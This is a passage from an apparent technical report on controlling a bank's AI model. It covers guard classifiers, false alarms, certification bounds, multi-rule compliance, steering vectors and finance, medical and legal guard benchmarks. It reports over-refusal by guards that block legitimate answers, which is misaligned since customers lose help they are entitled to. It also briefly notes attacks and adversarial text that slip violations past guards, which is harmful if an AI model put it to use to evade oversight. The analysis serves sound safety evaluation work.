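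If the bank edits its policy to allow answers about pensions, such a guard might keep blocking them. After each edit, the bank therefore has to check that the guard's verdicts have changed where they should and stayed the same elsewhere.

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of check on a small guard that returns scores instead of text, with one output for whether an action complies with the policy and another for whether it is safe. When the researchers cut the data retention limit from 90 to 30 days, the compliance output still approved all six actions that had become violations. The safety output caught all six, but it also flagged six actions that kept data for only 14 days, which both versions of the rule allowed.

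Ordinary code is safer for rules with exact conditions. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) reports tests in which 25 per cent of unauthorised requests succeeded when the agent had the full policy in its instructions, and 18 per cent when a separate model checked the policy. Two of the six checking models allowed over 40 per cent of unauthorised requests, and another rejected 40 per cent of legitimate ones. Code that checked the exact conditions let no unauthorised requests through. The bank can likewise leave the ombudsman's details to a program once a guard has recognised a complaint.

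### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 answers a day and 1 per cent of them break a rule. The guard has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, meaning that it flags 5 per cent of acceptable answers. On an average day, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that break a rule | 90 | 10 | 100 |
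| Acceptable answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All answers | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged answers, or 15 per cent, are real violations. In general, where b is the share of answers that break a rule:

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

If the system blocks everything the guard flags, it withholds more than five acceptable answers for every violation it stops. This looks like over-refusal to customers, even if the assistant itself never declined a legitimate question.

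Published precision figures do not show this problem because about half the texts in the tests are violations. AdaGuard-8B's precision was 96 per cent on its own test and 77 per cent on DynaBench. The figures from Feng and colleagues imply false positive rates of about 3 and 21 per cent respectively. If only 1 per cent of the bank's answers broke a rule, precision would be about 21 per cent with the error rates from AdaGuard's own test and 3 per cent with those from DynaBench.

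Some guards let the operator choose how readily they raise an alarm. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe one that begins its verdict with either "safe" or "unsafe". The software reads the logits z of these two tokens and calculates:

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

It flags the text if this probability reaches a threshold the operator sets. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more violations through, the same trade-off as changing the criterion in signal detection theory. The bank's guard has a discriminability d′ of 2.93. If the bank raises the threshold until the false positive rate falls to 0.5 per cent, and d′ stays the same, recall drops to 64 per cent. The guard then flags about 64 violations and 50 acceptable answers a day, so 56 per cent of its alarms are correct, but 36 violations reach customers instead of ten.

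A second guard can reduce false alarms without such a high threshold. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content in sensitive areas, then a slower reasoning model to review it. If the bank's second guard had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, it would confirm 81 of the 90 violations and only 25 of the 495 false alarms. About 77 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real, though 19 violations a day would now get through. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because both guards can wrongly flag a sentence that only sounds like advice.

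The bank can also have the assistant rewrite a flagged answer instead of withholding it. A false alarm then delays the answer and perhaps removes some detail, but the customer still gets a reply. *RePolicy* (2026), which presents another policy-reading guard, recommends adding access controls, logging and human oversight for high-stakes uses, because a guard's decisions can only be as complete and correct as its policy.

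### Reducing the delay

Written reasoning makes a guard slower. Li and colleagues timed several guards on one A100 graphics processor, checking one text at a time. The averages over two tests were:

| Guard | Accuracy | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, verdict only | 69.3% | 0.24 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B, with written reasoning | 71.1% | 8.38 seconds |
| DynaGuard-4B | 70.2% | 0.23 seconds |
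| DynaGuard-8B | 76.7% | 1.30 seconds |
| Latent Policy Guardrail | 84.5% | 0.75 seconds |

The researchers' own method, the Latent Policy Guardrail, replaces the written reasoning with ten internal steps. At each step, the model feeds its activations back in as the next input instead of turning them into a word. Four steps cover what the user is trying to do and six cover the relevant rules. The model then writes a short verdict with the numbers of any broken rules. During training, it learns to match the activations of a "teacher" model that writes its reasoning in full.

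Most of the method's lead in accuracy comes from one of the two tests, where it scored 96.9 per cent against DynaGuard-8B's 81.7 per cent after training on similar data. On a harder version of DynaBench, with reordered and deleted rules, the two scored almost the same, at 72.2 and 71.8 per cent. The bank also loses the written reasoning, although it still gets the rule numbers for its records.

Jev-Guard saves more time by generating no text. Hu and colleagues report that it takes about 58 milliseconds per check, compared with 514 milliseconds for a guard that writes its verdict and has almost the same accuracy. Jev-Guard can also choose the relevant policy from a tree of 73. Together, choosing the policy, checking the text and deciding whether an agent may act take about 240 milliseconds. In simulated office and banking work, agents under Jev-Guard completed 51 of 64 normal tasks, compared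 with 57 under a slower language-model judge. The sample is too small to show a real difference, but a faster guard that blocks more legitimate work may not save time overall.

Guards also require extra computing. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16 per cent of total compute.

### Checking an answer already on the screen

Chat assistants usually show their answers as they write them, but a bank that wants to check the complete answer first has to hold the text back. If the assistant writes a 200-token answer at 50 tokens a second and the check takes 0.75 seconds, the customer waits 4.75 seconds for the first word. A faster check could save at most 0.75 seconds, because the other four are spent writing the answer.

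Checking each sentence as soon as the language model finishes it shortens the wait, but the guard then has to assess "Many savers would choose Fund A" without the next sentence, which might explain why their choice isn't relevant to this customer.

The system can also show the answer while the guard is still checking it. OpenAI sometimes does this with its internal reasoning guard, so that users get a fast response and the system can still intervene. But the customer may read a fund tip before the software removes it, and even if a correction follows, the bank has still given the advice. One compromise would be to hold back only answers about investments until the check is complete.

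### Domain certification

None of these guards can guarantee that it will catch every violation. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical guarantee for one kind of rule, scope. Its method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model trained only on text from the permitted domain, such as the bank's past conversations about its services.

The general model writes an answer y of N tokens to the customer's message x. Let L(y | x) be the probability that the general model gave to this answer, and G(y) the probability that the guide model gives to it without seeing the message. The system accepts the answer if:

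log₂[L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ k × N

The setting k determines how strict the test is. If the answer fails, the general model tries again. After T failed attempts in total, the system declines to answer.

Suppose the general model gives the tokens of a sentence about overdrafts an average probability of 0.1, and the guide model gives them 0.05. The ratio per token is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. For a line of poetry, the general model also averages 0.1 per token but the guide model averages only 0.01, so the logarithm is 3.32. With k = 2, the system accepts the sentence about overdrafts and rejects the poetry.

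The guarantee follows directly from the test. The system can output an answer only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and it makes at most T attempts, so:

probability of output y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

For the line of poetry, with one attempt, the bound is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the customer's message, so the bound holds for every possible message, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

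Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer-science news and medical questions. They chose settings that rejected 10 per cent of acceptable texts. In all three tests, 95 per cent of the out-of-domain texts then had a bound below 1 in 10 billion.

A stricter guarantee makes the system reject more correct answers. In the medical test, Llama-3 8B scored 73.4 per cent on a standard set of questions without the method. Its score fell to 66.7 per cent when the method limited the probability of each out-of-domain text in the test set to at most 1 in 100,000, and to 47.7 per cent when the limit was 1 in 10 billion.

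The bound is also weaker than it first appears, because it applies to each answer separately. There are countless ways to write a poem, so the chance of getting one could be substantial even if each version is extremely unlikely. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot add up the bounds for every forbidden answer, so they use the worst case in a finite test set. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that tightens the lower bound on the total probability of harmful output, which is the least that probability could be. To show that its assistant was safe enough, the bank would also need a low upper bound.

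The certificate does not cover the truth of an answer or any rule within the domain. "You should buy our tracker fund" is a sentence about the bank's services, so the guide model may assign it a high probability. The guide model also scores the answer without the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax assistant may correctly answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The same answer could pass the test if someone asks how often to shower.

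VALID also needs the probability of every token in the general model's answer, which many closed models do not provide. Each new domain needs its own guide model, so a bank, for example, would have to collect data and train one. The guide model in the medical test was trained on about 200,000 questions and answers, but it had only 184 million weights, far fewer than the model it checked.

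## What happens when many controls apply at once?

Most of the experiments so far tested one rule or one quality at a time, but the bank needs all six of its rules to hold together. Suppose the assistant follows each rule 95 per cent of the time and the failures are independent. The chance that an answer follows all six is:

0.95⁶ = 0.735

If an assistant follows each of six rules 95 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, about 74 per cent of its answers comply with all six. With ten rules, full compliance falls to 60 per cent. To reach 95 per cent full compliance with six rules, the assistant would have to follow each one about 99.1 per cent of the time.

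Rules don't always fail independently, so the share of answers that comply fully can be higher or lower than independence implies. The rules might all fail in the same answers, for example because the assistant stops following the system prompt in a long conversation, and then 95 per cent of answers still comply fully. If no answer breaks more than one rule, the six failure rates of 5 per cent add up to 30 per cent, and only 70 per cent of answers comply fully.

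The calculation is too pessimistic for simple questions, because a customer who asks about opening hours is unlikely to prompt the assistant to recommend a fund. But several experiments show that adding rules makes an assistant worse at following each one, and the calculation is too optimistic when this happens.

### How quickly compliance falls

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with one to 12 rules. The rules came from 36 types, all checkable by a program. One prompt asked for a short essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

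For k rules, the average share of individual rules that the models followed was close to:

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

This gives 72 per cent for one rule and about 41 per cent for eight. Full compliance fell much faster. On the fitted curve, each extra rule cut it by nearly a third, and with eight rules the models followed all of them only 5.7 per cent of the time.

| Model | Individual rules followed | Prompts with every rule followed | Number of rules at which full compliance fell below half |
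|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |

Full compliance fell below 50 per cent at three rules or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Vasileva's conclusion that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six rules therefore describes only the two best models. Fifty per cent is also a low standard for a bank. If full compliance had to stay at 90 per cent, most of the models could handle only one or two rules.

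Within each model, failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of rules. The main exceptions were rules that depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences broke every rule that depended on the sentence count.

However, multiplying the averages across all models underestimates full compliance. Eight rules at 41 per cent each would give less than 0.1 per cent, far below the measured 5.7 per cent. The average mixes strong and weak models, and the strong ones probably produced most of the fully compliant answers. DeepSeek's two identical rates also suggest that it tended to follow either every rule or none. A larger output limit raised its threshold from three rules to five, so a lack of space was part of its problem. The bank therefore has to measure full compliance directly on its own model.

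### Which rules fail first

Compliance with rules about structure and order fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about words. The models always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but did so only 40 per cent of the time across all the prompts. For avoiding a particular word, the rate fell only from 98 to 90 per cent. Vasileva attributes the difference to the need to keep track of a count throughout the answer, whereas avoiding a word or producing JSON takes little tracking. The bank's ban on competitors' names and its complaint record should therefore hold up better than rules about counts, although software can enforce both anyway.

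The study left out tone, coherence and factual accuracy because a program cannot check them reliably. The bank's rules on scope, investments and plain language are more like these than like paragraph counts, so the results may not apply to them. Models might follow the bank's rules more often than the results suggest, because the test included some very unnatural rules. One was to avoid a given letter, which models did only 47 per cent of the time even when that was the only rule. Models might also follow the bank's rules less often, because a model that always counts paragraphs correctly may still misjudge what counts as a recommendation.

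### Instruction capacity

Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that tests applying several rules to the same text confuse two effects. As rules are added, the model may lose track of some of them, but each new rule also leaves fewer acceptable answers, so the task gets harder even if the model tracks the rules as well as before.

Kutomanov avoids this by giving a model rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. Each rule affects only its own words, and a program can determine the correct result. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 such rules while making 95 per cent of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19.

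These figures measure individual replacements rather than complete answers, so they don't contradict Vasileva's limit of five or six. If an answer used each of 38 rules once and the errors were independent, only 14 per cent of answers would be fully correct. The test also covered only one fairly old model.

The difficulty of the rules matters as much as their number. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, most of which named a word to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94 per cent of its essays with ten rules, 75 per cent with 20, 24 per cent with 40 and none with 80. If its failures were independent, these results imply that it followed each rule 99.4 per cent of the time with ten rules and 96.5 per cent with 40, even though most of the added rules were of the easier kind. Changing the layout of the rules, or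 moving them from the system prompt to the user's message, did not prevent the decline.

Models find it harder to follow several rules at once as a conversation gets longer. Kutomanov describes an earlier test in which compliance fell by more than 11 per cent over 50 turns with a single rule and by more than 38 per cent with several. The model judge in that test wrongly rejected 11.5 per cent of correct answers, so the single-rule decline is uncertain. In another experiment, repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points. The bank could try this in long conversations, but it would have to check for over-refusal, which a similar reminder caused in the scope tests.

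### Results on newer models

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tested newer models on writing documents. Some rules applied to a single section, such as "write this section in German", and others to the whole text. The scores are weighted averages of the requirements met, so they are higher than full compliance would be:

| Model | Rules for single sections | Rules for the whole text |
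|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The leading models did worse on the prompts with rules for the whole text, even though those prompts contained far fewer rules. Those prompts also had no outline, so the comparison is not clean. Still, the bank could try a fixed outline for its replies to complaints, with the ombudsman's details in the last section.

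LIFT also included rules about meaning, such as explaining why a sports championship matters to its followers. The leading models met nearly all of these, a more encouraging result than Vasileva's. But these rules required models to include content, not to leave it out as the bank's hardest rule does. The model that judged compliance also agreed only moderately with people (F1 score of 0.73).

Rules with exceptions inside exceptions are even harder to follow. On *IFHierBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 fully complied with 78.7 per cent of the prompts with the least nesting and 22.7 per cent of those with the most. A bank that adds "unless the customer already holds the product" to a rule should therefore test the new version as a separate rule.

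### Setting two qualities at once

Some controls need to specify how strong a quality should be. The bank might want a letter that is very clear and moderately polite. *Beyond Steering* (2025), a workshop paper, tested whether models can set such levels for one or two qualities. The full version, *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), tested three pairs of qualities on a scale from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible): humour and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, and assertiveness and formality.

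Three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters wrote arguments, stories and descriptions of data. The researchers controlled them only through prompts, so the paper does not compare prompting with steering or fine-tuning. For each task, GPT-4.1 compared the five versions in pairs and ranked them, for instance from least to most humorous. A correlation of 1 means the ranking matched the requested order exactly, and 0 means the two were unrelated.

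The results for humour in stories were:

| Model | Humour alone | With a fixed level of persuasiveness | With a random level of persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Llama lost most of its control over humour when the prompt also specified persuasiveness, but Qwen lost very little, so the claim in the paper's title is too strong for Qwen. Control over clarity was more fragile. In stories, Gemma's correlation for clarity fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt also set a fixed level of politeness. In arguments, Llama had no control over clarity even when the prompt specified nothing else.

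The correlations measure only the order of the versions. A model whose funniest story is barely amusing can still score 1, so even Qwen's results do not show that it would produce the requested amount of humour.

### Interference between steering vectors

An operator who can change a model's activations might add one steering vector for each quality. This works badly if the vectors point in similar directions. Suppose the vector for warmth is (1, 0) and the vector for flattery is (0.8, 0.6). The bank wants a warm assistant that does not flatter customers, so it adds the first and subtracts the second:

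(1, 0) − (0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.6)

The activations have moved by only 0.2 instead of 1 along the warmth direction, and by −0.2 instead of −1 along the flattery direction, so the two controls have mostly cancelled each other out. To get the full effect of both, the bank would have to multiply each vector by five. The combined vector would then be more than three times as long as either original vector, and could take the activations outside their normal range.

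*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of interference in Llama 2 7B. Its remedy gives each trait its own axis before steering, then converts the activations back. One version also sets each trait to a chosen position on its axis instead of pushing it by a fixed amount.

| Steering | Sycophancy score | Warmth score |
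|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, with vectors simply added | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with separate axes and set positions | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The remedy recovered 13 points of warmth, but the model was still much colder than before steering. The researchers attribute part of the remaining loss to a real link between the two traits. If they are right, rearranging the vectors cannot eliminate the loss completely.

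Vectors can also differ in length. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) found that some were up to 2.8 times as long as others, so the longest could dominate the sum. Its method builds one shared space from the directions of all the wanted traits. At each token, it checks which traits the activations oppose and rotates the part of the activations inside that space towards those traits, leaving the rest unchanged. Adding a trait requires no further training, and the paper reports more balanced control than adding the vectors gives. The main experiments tested at most three traits at a time, on models with up to 8 billion weights.

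*Beyond linear steering* describes K-Steering, which trains one classifier for all the traits on the model's activations and uses it to calculate each adjustment. The operator doesn't have to store and tune a vector for every trait, but does have to retrain the classifier when the list of traits changes.

### What training can add

Methods that train extra models can handle more qualities. *C3TG*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, coordinates up to 17, including joy, humour and a professional tone, each with a target strength. It combines the next-token distributions of several models, each fine-tuned for one quality. Classifiers then score the draft, and another model rewrites it in up to three stages. The scoring penalises changes to qualities that the rewrite did not target, so that making a text funnier does not also make it less professional. As with DExperts, the operator has to train and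 run the extra models.

LingGen (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) controls up to 40 measurable features, such as the number of words, clauses per sentence and reading level. A small network turns the target values into a single vector, which LingGen adds to the marker at the start of the text. Elgaar and Amiri trained LingGen on 6.8 million short texts and hid a different selection of targets each time so that it would learn to work with any number of them.

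They measured each error in standard deviations, squared it and took the average, so lower is better:

| Method | 1 feature | 10 features | 20 features | 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no control | 1.96 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with a prompt | 4.22 | 2.63 | 2.36 | 3.11 |
| PTG, another trained controller | 2.11 | 2.29 | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| LingGen | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

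LingGen stayed accurate as the number of features grew, although it used a model with only 350 million weights. On average it missed the requested number of words by 1.76, while the prompted Llama model missed by 10.43. PTG did better than LingGen with all 40 features but much worse with one, so LingGen's main advantage is that it works with any number of features.

Adding a target can make another easier to meet. Fixing the number of sentences, for example, made it easier to control the number of words per sentence. But some targets conflicted. Asking for more varied vocabulary made it harder to control length and reading level, which matters to a bank that wants plain letters without constant repetition.

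An error of 1 still means the text typically misses its target by a whole standard deviation. LingGen also writes at most 100 tokens, and adding a feature requires a program to measure it and another round of training. These results are good evidence that training can improve control over many measurable qualities, but not that it would help with the ban on recommendations, because the bank has no program to measure whether a text follows it.

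### Dividing the rules between layers

The bank does not have to make one model follow six rules at once. It can give each rule to the control that suits it best and use another as a backup:

| Rule | Main control | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer only about the bank's services | A guard that checks the customer's message | An instruction that defines the scope |
| 2. Never recommend an investment | An instruction with a precise definition and examples | A guard that checks the whole answer before the customer sees it |
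| 3. Give the ombudsman's details in a complaint | A guard that recognises complaints, and a program that adds the details | An instruction |
| 4. Never name competitors | A word search, or a token mask on an open-weight model | An instruction to discuss only the bank's products |
| 5. Write for a general reader | An instruction | A readability formula that triggers a rewrite |
| 6. File a structured complaint record | A decoding constraint that enforces the schema | An "unclear" category that sends the record to an employee |

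If software made rules 3, 4 and 6 hold every time, the assistant would have only three rules left to follow. If the assistant follows each rule it is given 95 per cent of the time, full compliance would rise from 74 to 86 per cent. In practice, rule 3 would still fail whenever the guard missed a complaint, but a shorter prompt might help the assistant follow the remaining rules more often.

Another advantage is that software can report a failure. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) notes that a model gives no warning when it drops an instruction. The paper also found that rewriting a crowded prompt once, before use, helped smaller models most and was unnecessary for the strongest ones. A bank using a small model could therefore try rewriting its prompt before adding more layers.

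False alarms accumulate the same way failures do. If the bank ran a separate guard for each of its six rules, and each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of acceptable answers, together they would flag 26 per cent. This is another reason to use ordinary code for rules with exact conditions.

The order of the layers matters too. A rewrite for plainer language could turn "this fund has lower charges" into "this fund is better value", which is a recommendation. The guard therefore has to check the text after the last rewrite.

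### When two layers miss the same violation

Adding a guard reduces the error rate, but by how much depends on which violations it misses:

remaining error = share of answers that break the rule × share of those violations that the guard misses

Suppose 5 per cent of the assistant's answers about investments contain a recommendation, and the guard missed 10 per cent of violations in a general test. If the guard does equally well on the assistant's own mistakes, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 per cent of answers will still reach customers with a recommendation. That is 50 out of 10,000 answers, compared with 500 without the guard.

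If the guard misses exactly the recommendations that the assistant makes, all 500 get through. The actual number is probably lower than that, but higher than if the two failed independently. The assistant already avoids obvious recommendations, so the ones it makes tend to be subtle, and those are also the hardest for a guard to spot. If half of the assistant's recommendations are subtle, and the guard misses 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, the remaining error is 1.75 per cent, three and a half times the figure for independent failures.

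Retrying with the same model adds even less protection than adding a separate layer. Vasileva had three models answer each prompt five times and counted a success if any answer followed every rule. For GPT-5.2, this raised full compliance by at most 22 percentage points, rather than the 53 expected from independent attempts, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Asking a model to plan its answer first did not reliably help, and asking it to check and correct its answer helped the weakest of the three models most.

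The bank can measure the overlap by having people find real violations in the assistant's answers and then running the guard on them. If 5 per cent of answers contained violations, reviewing 2,000 answers would yield about 100 violations. If the guard caught 90 of them, its true recall on the assistant's mistakes would probably be between 83 and 94 per cent.

### Contradictory rules

If two rules contradict each other, adding more layers cannot satisfy both. Suppose a customer complains that a payment to Lloyds has disappeared. An accurate complaint record has to name Lloyds, but rule 4 bans the name. A strict reading of rule 1 would also forbid the ombudsman details that rule 3 requires, because the ombudsman is not one of the bank's services.

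If the bank does not specify which rule takes priority in such conflicts, the outcome will depend on the model's default tendencies. Vasileva included 444 prompts that were impossible to satisfy, such as one that banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". The models usually included the word and never avoided the letter. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers that added up to a given total, the models usually followed the ban. These preferences were consistent across all 15 models, but nobody had chosen them, and they might not match the bank's legal duties.

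One solution is a rule that ranks the other rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gives an example that puts the user's explicit instructions first and safety and legal rules second. It stresses that the people who design the rules should decide the order. The bank could not use the example order, because a customer could then get a fund tip by insisting on it. It might instead put legal duties first, then the ban on recommendations, then the rules on scope, competitors' names and plain language, in that order. Its compliance staff should set this order, since they answer for the result.

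Writing an exception into the rule itself is often clearer than ranking the rules. With "Never name competitors, except in a complaint record or when confirming a customer's own payment", the model doesn't have to decide which rule takes priority. The bank then has to add the same exception to every layer. If it changes only the instruction, the assistant will correctly write "Lloyds", but the word search will still block the answer.

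## Why are specialised domains harder to control?

The bank's ban on recommending investments comes from financial regulation, and hospitals and law firms have comparable rules. General-purpose guards miss most violations of such rules, and the technical subject matter does not fully explain why. Some guards are good at catching financial fraud, which is wrong whoever commits it, but much worse at catching ordinary sentences that only some speakers are allowed to say.

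### Guards tested on financial questions

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg list 12 kinds of risky content for investment firms and their software suppliers. They add two open categories, one for local laws and one for the needs of a particular product. Some categories, such as offensive language, would suit any chatbot, but "impartiality" is specific to finance. It covers telling users what to buy or sell, forecasting prices and suggesting whom to trade with, so it is close to the bank's ban on recommendations.

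The test data came from four events where engineers, security staff and finance specialists tried to make question-answering systems misbehave. Trained annotators labelled 10,400 user messages and 7,340 answers, and found that 5,898 of the messages and 772 of the answers broke a rule. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guard should flag.

Gehrmann and colleagues ran the guards Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3, AEGIS and ShieldGemma on these texts, once with each guard's original list of harms and once with the financial categories added to its prompt. The table gives the lowest and highest recall among the four guards on user messages. Any alarm counted as a success, even one for the wrong reason.

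| Category | Violations | Recall with the original prompt | Recall with the financial categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 930 | 0–32% | 1–73% |
| Misconduct, such as insider trading | 597 | 16–43% | 19–56% |
| Disclosing confidential information | 692 | 1–14% | 2–24% |
| Disclosing personal information | 701 | 0–41% | 0–41% |
| Irrelevant subjects | 454 | 6–13% | 0–16% |

Almost every guard missed "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks the American stock market. Only ShieldGemma with the added categories caught most impartiality violations, but it also flagged 32.8 per cent of the ordinary business questions. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 questions and 100 of them ask for a recommendation. At these rates, the guard would catch 73 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 3,250 of the other 9,900.

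The guards did even worse on the systems' answers, where the highest overall recall was 25 per cent. Answers matter more to the bank than customers' questions, because its rule is about what the assistant says.

Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that the added categories helped so little because fine-tuning had taught each guard to recognise its own list of harms, and new definitions in the prompt could not override that training. Llama Guard 3's results fit this explanation. With the added categories, its recall for impartiality rose only from 32 to 35 per cent, while the number of ordinary questions it wrongly flagged rose from about one to 34. Its discriminability (d′) fell from about 2.5 to 1.2, although the 2.5 is based on only about one false alarm.

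But the guards also did badly on "social media headline risk", even though it covers familiar subjects such as violence, drugs and hate. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.34 on this category, compared with 0.94 on its developers' own test. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a violation. None of the guards flagged "but Indian Govt is corrupt right?", which Bloomberg's annotators counted as a violation but many people would consider a fair question.

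### Would a newer guard do better?

Newer guards such as DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard take a written policy as input at run time, which should fix the problem that Gehrmann and colleagues describe. DynaGuard-8B did far better than Llama Guard 3 on policies it had not seen. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the rules in that test were general instructions, such as "Never use emojis". A guard that can enforce such rules may still miss a request for investment advice.

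Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinVault*, tested gpt-oss-safeguard with a policy written for finance. They attacked AI agents in 31 simulated financial workflows, such as approving a loan, and measured how many of the attacks each guard detected:

| Guard | Attacks detected | Legitimate cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.10% | 29.91% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.38% | 43.93% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 22.07% | 12.15% |

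Llama Guard 3 flagged legitimate cases more often than attacks, so it did worse than random flagging would have. The policy-reading guard raised fewer false alarms but missed nearly four attacks in five. The bank therefore can't assume that a guard will enforce a financial policy just because it can read one. These attacks used tricks such as role play and false claims of authority, so the results don't show how the guard would handle an ordinary question like "Should I buy SPY today?"

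### Financial crime is easier to recognise than advice

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a test with over 100,000 examples, based on more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight domains. The documents for finance and law came from bodies such as the US Treasury and state bar associations. Language models with weak safety training wrote messages that broke each rule, and the researchers had these rewritten as harmless messages on the same subjects.

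The researchers ran 19 guards on it. These are the F1 scores for six of them, with averages for all 19:

| Guard | Messaging on social media | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 61.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 38.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
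| Average of all 19 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 37.9 |

On average, finance was barely harder than social media, and the best guard scored higher on finance than any guard did on social media messages. The choice of guard mattered much more than the domain.

The financial rules in this test mostly cover fraud, insider trading, disinformation and money laundering, and the legal ones cover offences such as forging documents and fabricating evidence. A guard can detect these without knowing whether the speaker is a bank, a broker or a member of the public, whereas Bloomberg's impartiality category depends on who is speaking. The two studies therefore suggest that the difficulty comes more from rules tied to a speaker's role than from financial subject matter. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different guards and machine-written messages may reveal bad intentions more plainly than messages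 written by people.

A guard with a high F1 score can also be vulnerable to deliberate attacks. The 5B version of Granite Guardian scored 85.0 on finance, about the same as WildGuard. Kang and colleagues then took financial violations that five leading guards had all caught and added text designed to mislead them. With this text, 84.2 per cent of the violations got past Granite Guardian (5B), but only 3.6 per cent got past WildGuard.

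### Dangerous medical requests

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers medicine, which Poly-Guard does not. It tested 15 models on 1,100 risky medical requests in ten categories, including overdoses, covert poisoning and drug interactions. Many were worded like genuine clinical or educational questions. GPT-5 judged whether each answer contained unsafe content.

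The four closed models gave unsafe answers to between 0.2 and 8.7 per cent of the requests. Drug interactions were the weakest category for three of the four. Patients and pharmacists also have good reasons to ask about drug interactions, so the model has to infer why someone is asking.

Medical training did not reliably make models safer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered unsafely in 1.6 per cent of cases, compared with 61.2 per cent for UltraMedical, a medical model built on Llama 3.1, and 4.8 per cent for another medical version. A hospital that chooses a specialised model for its knowledge therefore has to test the model's safety separately.

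General guards did better here than on Bloomberg's financial categories. Two of the four that Li and colleagues tested blocked over 98 per cent of the requests, but another blocked only 46 per cent. Blocking a request also withholds safe advice, and someone asking about an overdose may urgently need to be told to call an ambulance.

Most of these requests, like those in Poly-Guard, would be dangerous no matter who answered them. We can therefore learn little from the test about rules such as "explain a medicine, but never change a patient's dose", where a doctor and a hospital's chatbot have different permissions.

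### Legal advice from general chatbots

In most American states, anyone may give general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a person's own situation. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, built a test of this boundary from 65 court decisions about people accused of practising law without a licence. They turned each case into a three-message conversation in which a user describes the problem and asks for the kind of help the court had reserved for lawyers.

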